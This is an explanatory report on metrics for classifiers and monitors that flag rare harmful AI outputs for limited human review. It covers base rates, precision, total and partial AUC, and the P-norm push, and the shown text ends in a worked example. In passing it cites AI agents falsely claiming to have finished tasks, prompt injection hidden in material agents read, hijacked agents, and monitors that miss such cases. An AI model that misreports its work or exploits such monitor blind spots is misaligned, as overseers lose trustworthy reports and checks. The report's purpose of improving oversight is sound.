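# Evaluation metrics for classifiers that flag rare harmful outputs for human review

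## What has to be measured when people read only the highest-scored outputs?

Many operators of AI systems run a classifier over everything the system produces. It gives each output a score, and a higher score means that the output looks more like some particular harm. A large service produces far more text than its staff can read, so reviewers start with the highest-scored outputs and work down the list until their time runs out. Methods for judging such a classifier come from medical testing, computer security and, lately, the monitoring of language models. These methods share the difficulty that harms are rare and reading takes a lot of time. Most standard measures describe how well a classifier sorts the whole list, although reviewers read only a small part of it.

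A *harmful output* (a positive) is one that a careful reviewer would judge to be the kind of harm the classifier is meant to detect. Every other output is *benign* (a negative), even if it is wrong or objectionable in some other way. *Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are harmful. The *review budget* is the number of outputs people can read in a given period, and the *review queue* holds the highest-scored outputs, as many as the budget allows.

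Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful (a prevalence of 0.01%), and reviewers can read 1,000 (0.1%). Prevalence this low does occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.01%, and the share with signs of suicidal thinking at 0.05%. Harmful replies to those messages would be rarer still.

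### The queue depends only on the order of the scores

Gulati and Wunder (2026) formalize this arrangement in *Auditing the Judge* for language models that grade their own answers. Reviewers check a fixed number of the most suspect answers, with ties at the cutoff broken at random. The queue depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the queue unchanged. The scores therefore don't need to be calibrated, which would require that a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of harm. Calibration matters for other policies, such as blocking every output above a stated probability of harm.

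A *threshold* is the score at or above which the classifier flags an output. With a fixed queue of a thousand outputs, the threshold is the thousandth-highest score, which changes from day to day with the traffic. If the operator fixes the threshold instead, the reviewers' workload varies.

Tied scores can keep reviewers from finding most of the harmful outputs. Many monitors built on language models score outputs from 1 to 10, and a lot of benign material can get a 10. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that any threshold that flags anything will flag every benign case with the top score. One monitor they built gave that score to about a quarter of benign cases. Suppose that in the running example all 100 harmful outputs score 10, but so do 1% of the benign ones. Then 10,099 outputs are tied for 1,000 review places, and choosing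 among them at random finds about ten of the harmful ones.

Sorting by score also assumes that the outputs most likely to be harmful are the ones most worth reading. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) disputes this for wrong answers from language models, arguing that priority should also depend on how much damage an error would do, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, and how much effort the check takes. The objection is fair, but the running example avoids it by treating every harmful output as equally worth finding and every review as requiring the same effort.

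### Four outcomes and three rates

Each output is harmful or benign, and the classifier either flags it or does not. Suppose that on one day 60 of the 100 harmful outputs land in the queue:

| | In the queue (flagged) | Not in the queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign | 940 (false positives) | 998,960 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
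| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign outputs that it flags (940 of 999,900, or 0.094%). *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful (60 of 1,000, or 6%). The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 940 outputs, which are a tiny share of all benign outputs but most of the flagged ones.

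Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a classifier labels correctly, is useless at this prevalence because a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, while the one in the table is 99.90% accurate.

### What the budget fixes in advance

Every review goes to either a harmful or a benign output, so

reviews = harmful × TPR + benign × FPR

and in the running example

1,000 = 100 × TPR + 999,900 × FPR.

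If no harmful output reaches the queue, benign outputs take all 1,000 places and the false-positive rate is 1,000 / 999,900, or just over 0.10%. If all 100 harmful outputs reach it, benign outputs take the other 900 places and the rate is about 0.09%. As long as reviewers read all 1,000 outputs, every classifier's false-positive rate falls within this range, however well it detects harmful outputs. A reported rate of 0.1% therefore reflects how many outputs the reviewers can read.

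The review budget also constrains precision, which equals the harms found divided by 1,000, or a tenth of recall here. Even a perfect ranking, with all 100 harms in the first 100 places, gives reviewers a queue that is 90% benign, so the highest possible precision is 10%, which would look poor in most settings. Reviewers who pick 1,000 outputs at random see a thousandth of the traffic and find an average of 0.1 harms a day, or one every ten days. The 60 harms in the table are 600 times that daily average. If the budget were smaller than the number of harms, precision could reach 100% but recall could not. With 50 reviews a day, for example, recall could not exceed 50%.

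The harm that slips through follows from the same counts. Gulati and Wunder show that the share of harmful items among the unreviewed ones equals

prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − share reviewed).

For the table, the leftover risk is 0.01% × 0.4 / 0.999, about 0.004%, or 40 in 999,000. They warn that once prevalence and budget are fixed, recall and leftover risk both depend only on the number of harmful outputs missed, so a report that cites improvement in both is counting the same improvement twice.

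Some researchers cap the share of all traffic that goes to review, and others cap the share of benign traffic that does. Pramod and colleagues prefer the cap on benign traffic because an operator can set the threshold using only benign cases, without knowing how common misuse is. They add that the two caps coincide when misuse is rare, since nearly everything flagged is then benign. The narrow range from 0.09% to 0.10% supports this.

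Recall, by contrast, means little without a stated review budget. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, refitted one detection pipeline to review budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and recall was 0.26, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.69. Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% did not raise recall, which a single recall figure could not have shown. At the same budget, recall can differ widely between detectors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looks for "false successes", runs in which an AI agent claims to have finished a task but has not. When reviewers read the top 10% of runs, a small text classifier found 72% of these failures and the strongest language-model judge found 13%. All of these budgets are at least ten times the 0.1% in the running example.

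### Precision by Bayes' rule

Developers often test a classifier at a threshold of their own choosing and quote its recall and false-positive rate. Bayes' rule turns that pair into precision once prevalence is known:

precision = (prevalence × TPR) / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR).

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is the share that are flagged at all.

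A classifier can have a precision of only 0.9% even with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, figures that many people would call good. On a day's traffic, it flags 90 harmful outputs and 9,999 benign ones (1% of 999,900). Reviewers would see about 111 benign outputs for each harmful one, and the total of 10,089 flags is about ten times what they can read.

If reviewers read a random thousand of those flags, they find about nine harms. The two quoted rates are compatible with anything from 0 to 90 harms in the highest-scored thousand, because they describe only one threshold, about nine thousand places further down the ranking.

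The formula also shows that any large gain in precision has to come from a lower false-positive rate. Reducing that rate to 0.1% at the same recall would raise precision from 0.89% to 8.3%, while perfect recall at the same false-positive rate would raise it only to 0.99%.

The early statement of this argument for computer monitoring belongs to Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to programs that search computer logs for break-ins, and a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. He opens with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for the sick and for the healthy alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being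 ill. People who guess a much higher figure have ignored how rare the disease is, and that mistake is the base-rate fallacy. (OpenAI's 2025 post falls back on a disease of exactly this rarity to explain its own false positives.)

Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false-positive rate, the proportion falls to 58%. If operators instead accept 100 false alarms a day, at best about 2% of alarms are real. In this example, the proportion of real alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on recall.

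Axelsson also claims, on weaker evidence, that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all of them, even when there are few enough to check. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators stop trusting alarms well before half of them are false. By that standard, the running example fails even with a perfect ranking. But his officer answers alarms between other duties, whereas a reviewer whose job is to read a queue expects most of it to be benign. His claim about trust may therefore not apply to the review of AI outputs, although his arithmetic applies unchanged.

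Two decades later Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be. The problem has since appeared at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools and uses language models to flag faulty responses for analysts to review. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that before they recalibrated the system, 24 of 4,002 flags were genuine, a precision of 0.6%. In their experience, a false-positive rate of 1% is enough for false alarms to swamp the real failures.

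### The ROC curve and total AUC

All the rates so far are for a single threshold. As the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest, recall and the false-positive rate both climb from 0 to 1. The *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Random scores give a straight diagonal line, while a good classifier's curve rises steeply at the left edge. In the running example, the whole review queue lies in the first thousandth of the horizontal axis, which is too narrow to see on an ordinary plot.

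*Total AUC* is the area under the whole curve, 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It also equals the chance that a random harmful output outscores a random benign one, with a tie counted as half. If the threshold is set at one harmful output's score, the false-positive rate is the share of benign outputs that score higher. One minus that rate is the chance that this harmful output outscores a random benign one. Averaging this chance over all harmful outputs gives the area under the curve, so the two definitions agree.

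High AUC values are less impressive under the pairwise interpretation. A total AUC of 0.99 means that the average harmful output has 1% of benign outputs ranked above it. That is 9,999 outputs, and reviewers can read only 1,000. The same average could occur if most harmful outputs ranked at the very top and a few ranked far down, or if all of them ranked near ten-thousandth and reviewers found none.

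Gulati and Wunder prove a related identity. If one computes recall at every possible budget, from no reviews to a review of everything, and takes the plain average, the result is

prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × total AUC.

At a prevalence of 0.01%, total AUC differs from average recall over all budgets by at most 0.00005. Recall at a budget of 800,000 reviews a day therefore counts as much as recall at 50,000, and all the budgets up to 1,000 together carry a thousandth of the weight. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, total AUC did not establish a difference between two ways of scoring answers, but one of them caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when 5% of answers were reviewed.

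Unlike precision, total AUC doesn't change when harms become rarer, provided the kinds of outputs within the harmful and benign classes stay the same, because both axes of the ROC curve are rates within one class. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) reports that precision at the same point on a simulated ROC curve was 0.87 with one positive for every 9 negatives and 0.39 with one for every 99. At the prevalence in the running example, Bayes' rule gives a precision of roughly 0.006 for that point.

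### Three tasks that need different numbers

Whether this stability is useful depends on the task. *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in oncology, treats a model's ability to rank patients, the accuracy of its predicted probabilities and its clinical benefit as separate questions, each with its own test. Evaluating classifiers that flag AI outputs for human review requires a similar separation.

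An operator choosing between two classifiers wants to know which one puts more harmful outputs in front of reviewers. Both should score the same outputs and be given the same review budget. Prevalence then affects both equally, and the comparison depends only on which outputs each classifier ranks near the top.

Training adjusts a model in small steps, so it needs an objective that responds to small changes in the scores. The number of harmful outputs in the review queue is unsuitable because it changes only when a harmful output enters or leaves the top thousand. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute and must decide how heavily it should penalize mistakes among the highest-scored outputs. A substitute that trains a good classifier can still be a poor metric to report.

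**Forecasting what reviewers will see.** A manager who plans staffing needs to know how many harmful outputs reviewers will find, how many they will miss, and how many benign outputs they will read. Estimating these counts requires the prevalence of harmful outputs and the false-positive rate in live traffic, which no measure of ranking alone supplies. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) describes a detector with a total AUC of 0.879 whose precision would be 7.6% if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions. A change in prevalence can also change the forecast even if the classifier stays the same. If the service in the table had 50 harmful outputs a day instead of 100, the same recall of 60% would give reviewers 30 harmful outputs and 970 benign ones, and precision would fall by half.

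## How do total AUC and partial AUC differ at the top of the ranking?

In the running example, the review queue covers only false positive rates from 0 to 0.001, the first thousandth of the ROC plot's width. If two classifiers have the same curve beyond that range, their total AUCs can differ by at most 0.001, however different their queues are.

Suppose one classifier ranks 60 harmful outputs first and 1,000 benign outputs directly after them. A second classifier produces the same ranking, except that it puts those 1,000 benign outputs ahead of the 60 harmful ones. Reviewers find 60 harmful outputs a day with the first classifier and none with the second. The two classifiers order 60,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign output differently, out of about 100 million such pairs in a day's traffic. Their total AUC therefore differs by 0.0006, which usually disappears when developers round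 AUC to two decimals.

### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Total AUC can also favor the wrong classifier. Take two classifiers, A and B, whose ROC curves consist of straight lines. With the false-positive rate first and recall second, A's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.001, 0.60) and on to (1, 1). B's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.001, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.95) to (1, 1). Along a straight line, harmful outputs lie evenly among the benign ones, so the curves translate into counts:

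| Benign outputs, from the highest score down | Harmful outputs among them (A) | Harmful outputs among them (B) |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 60 | 5 |
| Next 98,990 | 4 | 90 |
| Last 899,910 | 36 | 5 |

A's total AUC is 0.80, with an area of 0.0003 under the first line of its curve and 0.7992 under the second. The areas under B's three lines are 0.000025, 0.0495 and 0.8775, for a total of 0.93, so B is clearly better by this measure.

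A does better than B when review capacity is limited, which reverses the earlier result. On the first segment of A's ROC curve, recall is 600 times the false-positive rate. Putting that into the budget equation gives a false-positive rate of 0.094% and a recall of 56.6%, so reviewers find about 57 harmful outputs a day. On B's first segment, recall is only 50 times the false-positive rate, and reviewers find about 5.

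Real classifiers could behave like A or B. A might detect one blatant form of the harm and score every other form no better than chance. B might detect the general subject, and so rank nearly all harmful outputs in the top tenth, but fail to separate them from *hard negatives*, benign outputs that closely resemble harmful ones. B's queue would then fill with news reports and fiction about the same subject.

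The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 6.4%, where both classifiers have a recall of 63%. B finds more harms than A only if people can read more than about 64,000 outputs a day. If one curve lay above the other throughout, the classifier with the higher total AUC would find more harms at every review budget.

ROC curves often cross, according to Hand (2009) in *Measuring classifier performance*. Developers usually improve a classifier in small steps and compare each version with the last, so the curves are similar and likely to cross somewhere. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier beat all the others along the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

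Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, say that only part of the ROC curve is informative when the data are imbalanced. For a review queue, that part depends on how many outputs the staff can read. A service with the same 100 harms in a million outputs, but enough staff to read 100,000, would use the part of the curve with false positive rates up to about 0.1.

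### The area up to a chosen false-positive rate

*Partial AUC* is the area under the ROC curve from a false-positive rate of 0 up to a chosen limit, β:

partial AUC(β) = ∫₀^β TPR(u) du

Here TPR(u) is the recall at a false-positive rate of u. Partial AUC goes back to McClish's *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (1989). McClish wanted to compare diagnostic tests when only some false-positive rates mattered, and used head CT scans as an example.

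Like total AUC, partial AUC has a pairwise form, which Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, trace to work by Dodd and Pepe in 2003. For one harmful and one benign output drawn at random, partial AUC is the chance that the harmful one scores higher and the benign one is in the highest-scored share β of benign outputs. Dividing by β gives the chance that a random harmful output outscores a random benign one from that top share, which is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to β.

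A small example by Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, can be checked by hand. Two scoring functions each rank four positives (P) and five negatives (N):

| | Order from the highest score to the lowest |
|---|---|
| First function | P N N P P P N N N |
| Second function | P P N N N N P P N |

The first function orders 14 of the 20 positive-negative pairs correctly, for a total AUC of 0.70, and the second orders 12 correctly, for 0.60. Partial AUC with β = 0.2 counts only the highest-scored of the five negatives. One of the four positives scores above that negative under the first function and two do under the second, so the partial AUC divided by β is 0.25 for the first function and 0.50 for the second.

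Partial AUC compares positives only with the negatives that each classifier scores highest, so two classifiers with the same partial AUC may be making mistakes on entirely different benign outputs. Narasimhan and Agarwal point out that this also makes partial AUC harder to train for, because the set of relevant negatives changes with the scores.

### Two ways to rescale it

The raw partial AUC is hard to interpret. According to the manual of the statistics program MedCalc, a perfect test scores 1.0 over the whole range but 0.2 over the range from 0 to 0.2, so raw values from studies with different limits are not comparable. In the running example, with β at 0.001, a perfect classifier would have a partial AUC of 0.001.

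Dividing by β puts the perfect score back at 1, but random scores then give β/2, which still changes with the limit. McClish's rescaling fixes both ends:

rescaled partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

Random scores achieve an area of β²/2, which is the area under the diagonal up to β, and a perfect ranking achieves β. The rescaled value is therefore 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, for any β. At a fixed β, neither rescaling changes which of two classifiers scores higher.

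| β | Benign outputs that count | Divided by β (A) | Divided by β (B) | McClish's rescaling (A) | McClish's rescaling (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | about 100,000 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | about 200,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 (total AUC) | 999,900 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

McClish's rescaling can make a useful classifier look close to random when β is very small. At β = 0.001, B scores 0.51, and random selection would score 0.5, but B puts about 5 harmful outputs a day in the queue, compared with 0.1 for random selection. For a small review budget, the partial AUC divided by β is easier to interpret, provided the report states β and which rescaling it uses.

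### Choosing β from the review budget

A is better at a limit of 0.1 and B is better at 0.2, and nothing in the mathematics favors one limit over the other. Someone who picks β after seeing the results can pick the winner. The limit should come from the budget instead:

β = reviews / benign outputs

This is about 0.001 in the running example. In this service, a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 would mean 100,000 or 200,000 reviews a day, though it may look small on a plot.

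Partial AUC can mislead even when its limit matches the review budget, because it also averages in recall at every smaller budget. Suppose reviewers could read 100,000 outputs a day, so that β is 0.1. A still has the higher partial AUC, 0.62 to 0.50, although reviewers would see 95 harms with B and only 64 with A. B overtakes A in recall at a false-positive rate of 6.4%, but its partial AUC does not catch up until β is about 0.14, because the average still includes the lower rates where A has higher recall. When the budget is a single known number, classifiers should be compared by their recall at that budget.

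Partial AUC makes more sense when the budget varies and any value up to β is about equally likely. If the budget never falls below some minimum, the area can start at that minimum instead of at 0. Narasimhan and Agarwal cover this general case of a range from α to β, and mention a 2008 competition on breast-cancer detection that used a range the organizers considered clinically relevant.

Few review teams have budgets spread evenly over a range, though. It is usually better to list the budgets that occur and average the recall at each, weighted by how often that budget occurs. This average needs no β. If people read 1,000 outputs each weekday and 300 each weekend day, they find about 317 of the week's 700 harms with A and about 28 with B.

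*Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ* (McClish, 1990) gives a method for comparing the true-positive rates of two tests directly and finding the range of false-positive rates over which they differ. The curves for A and B cross at about 64,000 reviews a day, so a team that will never come near that number can choose between them without an exact forecast of its review budget.

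### Limits on recall as well

Some versions of partial AUC restrict both axes of the ROC plot. *Two-way partial AUC*, as Yang and Ying define it, sets an upper bound on the false-positive rate and a lower bound on recall. It measures the area in the upper left of the plot, which amounts to comparing the highest-scored benign outputs with the *lowest*-scored harmful ones. The rationale is that a classifier is useful in practice only if it has both high recall and few false positives.

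That can suit an operator who must find nearly all of the harm and has the staff to do it, but it works badly when the review queue must be small. With a maximum false-positive rate of 0.001 and a minimum recall of 70%, A and B both score zero, although A finds eleven times as many harms as B. If the minimum recall is 50%, A reaches less than 2% of the largest possible area and B still scores zero.

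*Lower-left partial AUC* puts upper bounds on both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so it compares the highest-scored harmful outputs with the highest-scored benign ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed it for recommender systems in *Lower-Left Partial AUC*. A shopping site shows each user only the top K items, so its designers care about measures such as the share of relevant items in that list. In this report's terms, K is the review budget and that share is recall at budget.

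Shi and colleagues prove that lower-left partial AUC bounds top-K recall and precision when its limits match K. Suppose people could read only 50 outputs a day, with 100 harmful outputs as before. The measure then covers the 2,500 pairs formed by the top 50 harmful and top 50 benign outputs. Suppose the classifier orders 900 of these pairs correctly and 1,600 wrongly, and let k be the number of harmful outputs in the queue.

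- The queue then holds 50 − k benign outputs, so k of the top 50 benign outputs lie below it. Each harmful output in the queue outscores each of those, which makes at least k² correct pairs. Since there are only 900, k is at most 30.
- Each of the 50 − k harmful outputs outside the queue scores below each of the 50 − k benign outputs inside it, which makes at least (50 − k)² wrong pairs. Since there are only 1,600, k is at least 10.

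The proof assumes more positives than places in the list, but the running example has 100 harms and 1,000 places. The limit on recall therefore has no effect, and the measure becomes ordinary partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 0.001. The same counting still works, with 100 harmful outputs and the top 1,000 benign ones. A's value of 0.30 is compatible with 28 to 100 harms in the queue, and B's value of 0.025 with 3 to 50. These ranges overlap, so even at the right β a higher partial AUC does not guarantee a better queue. The true counts, 57 and 5, depend on how the harms are ranked within the top thousand.

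Even with bounds this wide, the relationship may be close in typical cases. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 random orderings of 1,000 positives and 50,000 negatives. The correlation between lower-left partial AUC and top-K recall exceeded 0.8 at the best settings, which limited both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The best limits were lower for smaller K. However, random orderings are a poor substitute for the output of trained classifiers, whose mistakes tend to cluster.

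They also argue that capping recall protects training from noise, because positives with very low scores are often labeling errors. Leaving these positives out is risky for harmful outputs, because a low score may instead mean that the classifier fails to recognize that kind of harm.

### The case for total AUC

Total AUC needs no choice of β, so different researchers get the same value from the same data. Hand, who went on to argue against the measure, lists this among its merits, along with its being a single number. Researchers can also compare their results with a large body of earlier work. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure ...*, estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using total AUC.

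The total AUC estimate is also steadier, because every benign output in the test set contributes to it. Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve for comparison ...*, say that researchers avoid the partial area partly because of a perceived loss of efficiency when curves do not cross. In that case, total AUC favors the same classifier as any partial area would, and it uses more of the data. A developer who doesn't yet know where a classifier will run, or how many people will read its flags, can reasonably start with total AUC.

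### Hand's objection and the reply

Hand's objection is about costs. Missing a harmful output does some damage, and reviewing a benign one wastes some effort. Once the ratio between these costs is known, there is a threshold that makes the expected loss as small as possible. If nobody knows the ratio, one can take the smallest loss at each plausible ratio and average these losses, giving more weight to the likelier ratios. Hand shows that total AUC amounts to such an average:

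average loss = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − total AUC)

The trouble lies in the weights. They depend on how the classifier's own scores are distributed, so every classifier gets a different set.

After the first 1,000 benign outputs, classifier A's remaining 40 harms lie among 998,900 benign ones. Reviewing them all is worthwhile only if a missed harm is at least as bad as about 25,000 wasted reviews, and 99.9% of the weight for A falls on this ratio. Classifier B's last 5 harms lie among 899,910 benign outputs, so 90% of the weight for B falls on a ratio of about 180,000 to 1, and most of the rest on 1,100 to 1. But the harm done by a missed output does not depend on which classifier missed it. Hand likens weighting the ratios differently for each classifier to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimeters, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

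His alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights are symmetric and treat equal misclassification costs as the most likely case, a choice he admits is partly arbitrary. These weights suit the running example poorly. Even in A's best stretch there are about 17 benign outputs for each harmful one, so flagging is worthwhile only if missing a harmful output is at least 17 times as bad as reviewing a benign one. The default gives less than 1% of its weight to cost ratios that high. Hand advises researchers who know something about the costs to supply their own weights. A sequel, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), revisits the default.

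The reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that users always set the best threshold for their costs. Many users do not know how to find it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best one in use. Flach and colleagues instead pick an output at random and use its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. They combine costs and prevalence into one number between 0 and 1, treat all its values as equally likely, and obtain

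expected loss = (1 − total AUC) / 2 + 1/4.

The weights are now the same for every classifier, so the inconsistency is gone. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is often bad.

The reply succeeds as an answer to the charge of incoherence, but the assumption behind it does not fit a review queue. Using a random output's score as the threshold means that every number of reviews from none to a million is equally likely, and half the time people would have to read more than 500,000 outputs. The average recall over all budgets that Gulati and Wunder link to total AUC rests on the same assumption. (Hand had already stated their formula in 2009, as a remark about screening.)

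Hand's objection does not apply to a fixed queue, as he later made clear. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* limits the charge of incoherence to cases where the decision about an object depends only on its own score and the threshold. In a queue, whether an output gets reviewed also depends on how many others score higher. Hand and Anagnostopoulos discuss this case, with medical screening and fraud detection as examples. When the operator fixes the share of cases to examine, different classifiers rightly have different thresholds, and total AUC is coherent.

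They add that averaging over many possible shares is relevant only while the share is unknown. Once it is known, they recommend count-based measures at that share, such as recall and precision. They also doubt that treating all shares as equally likely is ever appropriate. For a team with 1,000 reviews a day, this is a stronger reason to set total AUC aside than the dispute over costs.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

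A and B are invented, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a classifier can have a high total AUC and still fall far short of useful recall in practice. The study tested *activation monitors*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Operators of AI agents hope to use them to raise an alarm before an agent does something harmful.

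Gao fixed each monitor, set its thresholds on separate benign cases, and then ran the test. The thresholds had to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. On a dataset of high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had a total AUC of 0.957. Its recall was 0.64 at the 5% threshold and 0.74 at the 10% threshold.

Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting them, so to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate would stay under 5%, the threshold had to equal the highest score among the 69. The false-alarm rates in the test were 0.7% and 2.3%. Since the monitor reached a recall of 0.74 with 2.3% false alarms, its recall at an actual false-alarm rate of 5% would have been at least that high. The figure of 0.64 therefore reflects both the quality of the ranking and the caution required with so little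 data.

A text-only monitor tested on the same inputs had a total AUC of 0.940, only 0.017 lower than the other monitor's. But its recall at the 5% threshold was 0.38, which was 26 percentage points lower (95% interval 15 to 43 points). Both monitors had false-alarm rates below 1% at that threshold.

A second dataset, on predicting whether a model will refuse a request, had 372 benign cases for setting thresholds. The combined monitor reached a total AUC of 0.935. At the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, its recall was 0.72 and its actual false-alarm rate was 2.4%. At the 10% threshold, the false-alarm rate was 9.1%, close to the target, but recall was 0.78, so the monitor still missed more than a fifth of the refusals. Gao attributes the shortfall at the 5% threshold mainly to overlapping scores near the top of the ranking.

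The most extreme result comes from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. One monitor had a total AUC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 cases at the 5% threshold. Gao warns that the two figures measure different things, which weakens the comparison. The AUC describes single attempts, while the detection count treats ten attempts at the same task as one case.

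In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained a monitor for partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 10%. Total AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 0.78 to 0.81, with fewer false alarms. A developer selecting by total AUC would have rejected the better monitor. However, Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and recall fell from 0.72 to 0.57 in a version trained for the 5% limit. The run shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions on real data, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

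These limits are all at least 50 times the 0.1% in the running example. An operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases to certify a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, according to Gao's formula, and at least 2,995 for a 0.1% rate. An operator with a fixed queue takes the top thousand outputs and doesn't need to certify a threshold, but estimating partial AUC up to 0.1% still requires enough benign outputs in that range.

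### What partial AUC gives up

Even with 10,000 benign outputs in the test set, partial AUC at β = 0.001 uses only the ten with the highest scores, and each has a tenth of the weight after division by β. If one of the ten is a harmful output that a reviewer mislabeled, the partial AUC can be off by as much as 0.1. The same mistake would change total AUC by about 0.0001. Mislabeled harmful outputs are especially likely to be among these ten, because a good classifier gives them high scores.

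Partial AUC gives every benign output within its range equal weight, so it depends on the order of outputs within the queue. If A put its 60 harms in the first 60 places instead of spreading them through the top thousand, its partial AUC divided by β would double from 0.30 to 0.60, but reviewers who read the whole queue would find only about three more harms. The better order matters if reviewers sometimes stop early or if finding a harm an hour sooner prevents damage. Otherwise, most of that gain has no practical value.

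The weight drops abruptly to zero at the false positive rate β. A harmful output that scores just below the top 1,000 benign outputs adds nothing to the partial AUC, just like one ranked last, even though reviewers with a few extra minutes would reach only the first.

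## How does the P-norm push weight mistakes near the top?

*The P-Norm Push* (Rudin, 2009) proposed a training objective without the abrupt cutoff of partial AUC. Every benign output that outranks a harmful one adds to the objective, and the amount rises steeply with the number of harmful outputs ranked below it. The parameter p controls how steeply the amount rises.

### Height and price

The *height* of a benign output is the number of harmful outputs scored at or below it. In the running example, a benign output ranked below all the harmful ones has a height of 0, and one ranked above them all has a height of 100. If f is the score, xᵢ a harmful output and bₖ a benign one,

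height(k) = Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≤ f(bₖ)]

where the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

Adding up the heights of all benign outputs gives the number of wrongly ordered pairs. Without ties, this sum equals harmful × benign × (1 − total AUC), so minimizing it maximizes total AUC. Each wrongly ordered pair adds one to the sum, wherever it occurs in the ranking.

To make mistakes near the top cost more, Rudin replaces each height with a price. The price can be any convex function that increases with height, which means that each additional step costs at least as much as the one before. She mostly uses a power of the height, with p at least 1:

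Rₚ = Σₖ height(k)ᵖ

At p = 1, the penalty for a benign output equals its height, and the objective is equivalent to total AUC. At p = 4, raising a benign output from height 0 to height 1 adds 1 to the objective, while raising one from 99 to 100 adds about 3.9 million.

As p grows, the largest height dominates the sum. The p-th root of Rₚ is at least the largest height and at most that height times the p-th root of the number of benign outputs. With 999,900 benign outputs, this multiplier is about 32 at p = 4 and 1.24 at p = 64. It approaches 1 as p goes to infinity, so in the limit only the highest-scored benign output counts. (Two later methods, infinite push and TopPush, train for this limit directly.)

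### Two examples to check by hand

Rudin's smallest example has four positives (P) and four negatives (N). She compares one ranking with two others, each of which differs from it by a single swap between neighbors:

| | Order from the highest score to the lowest | Heights of the negatives | Sum of heights | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | P P N N P N P N | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 33 |
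| Swap at the bottom | P P N N P N N P | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 34 |
| Swap at the top | P N P N P N P N | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 98 |

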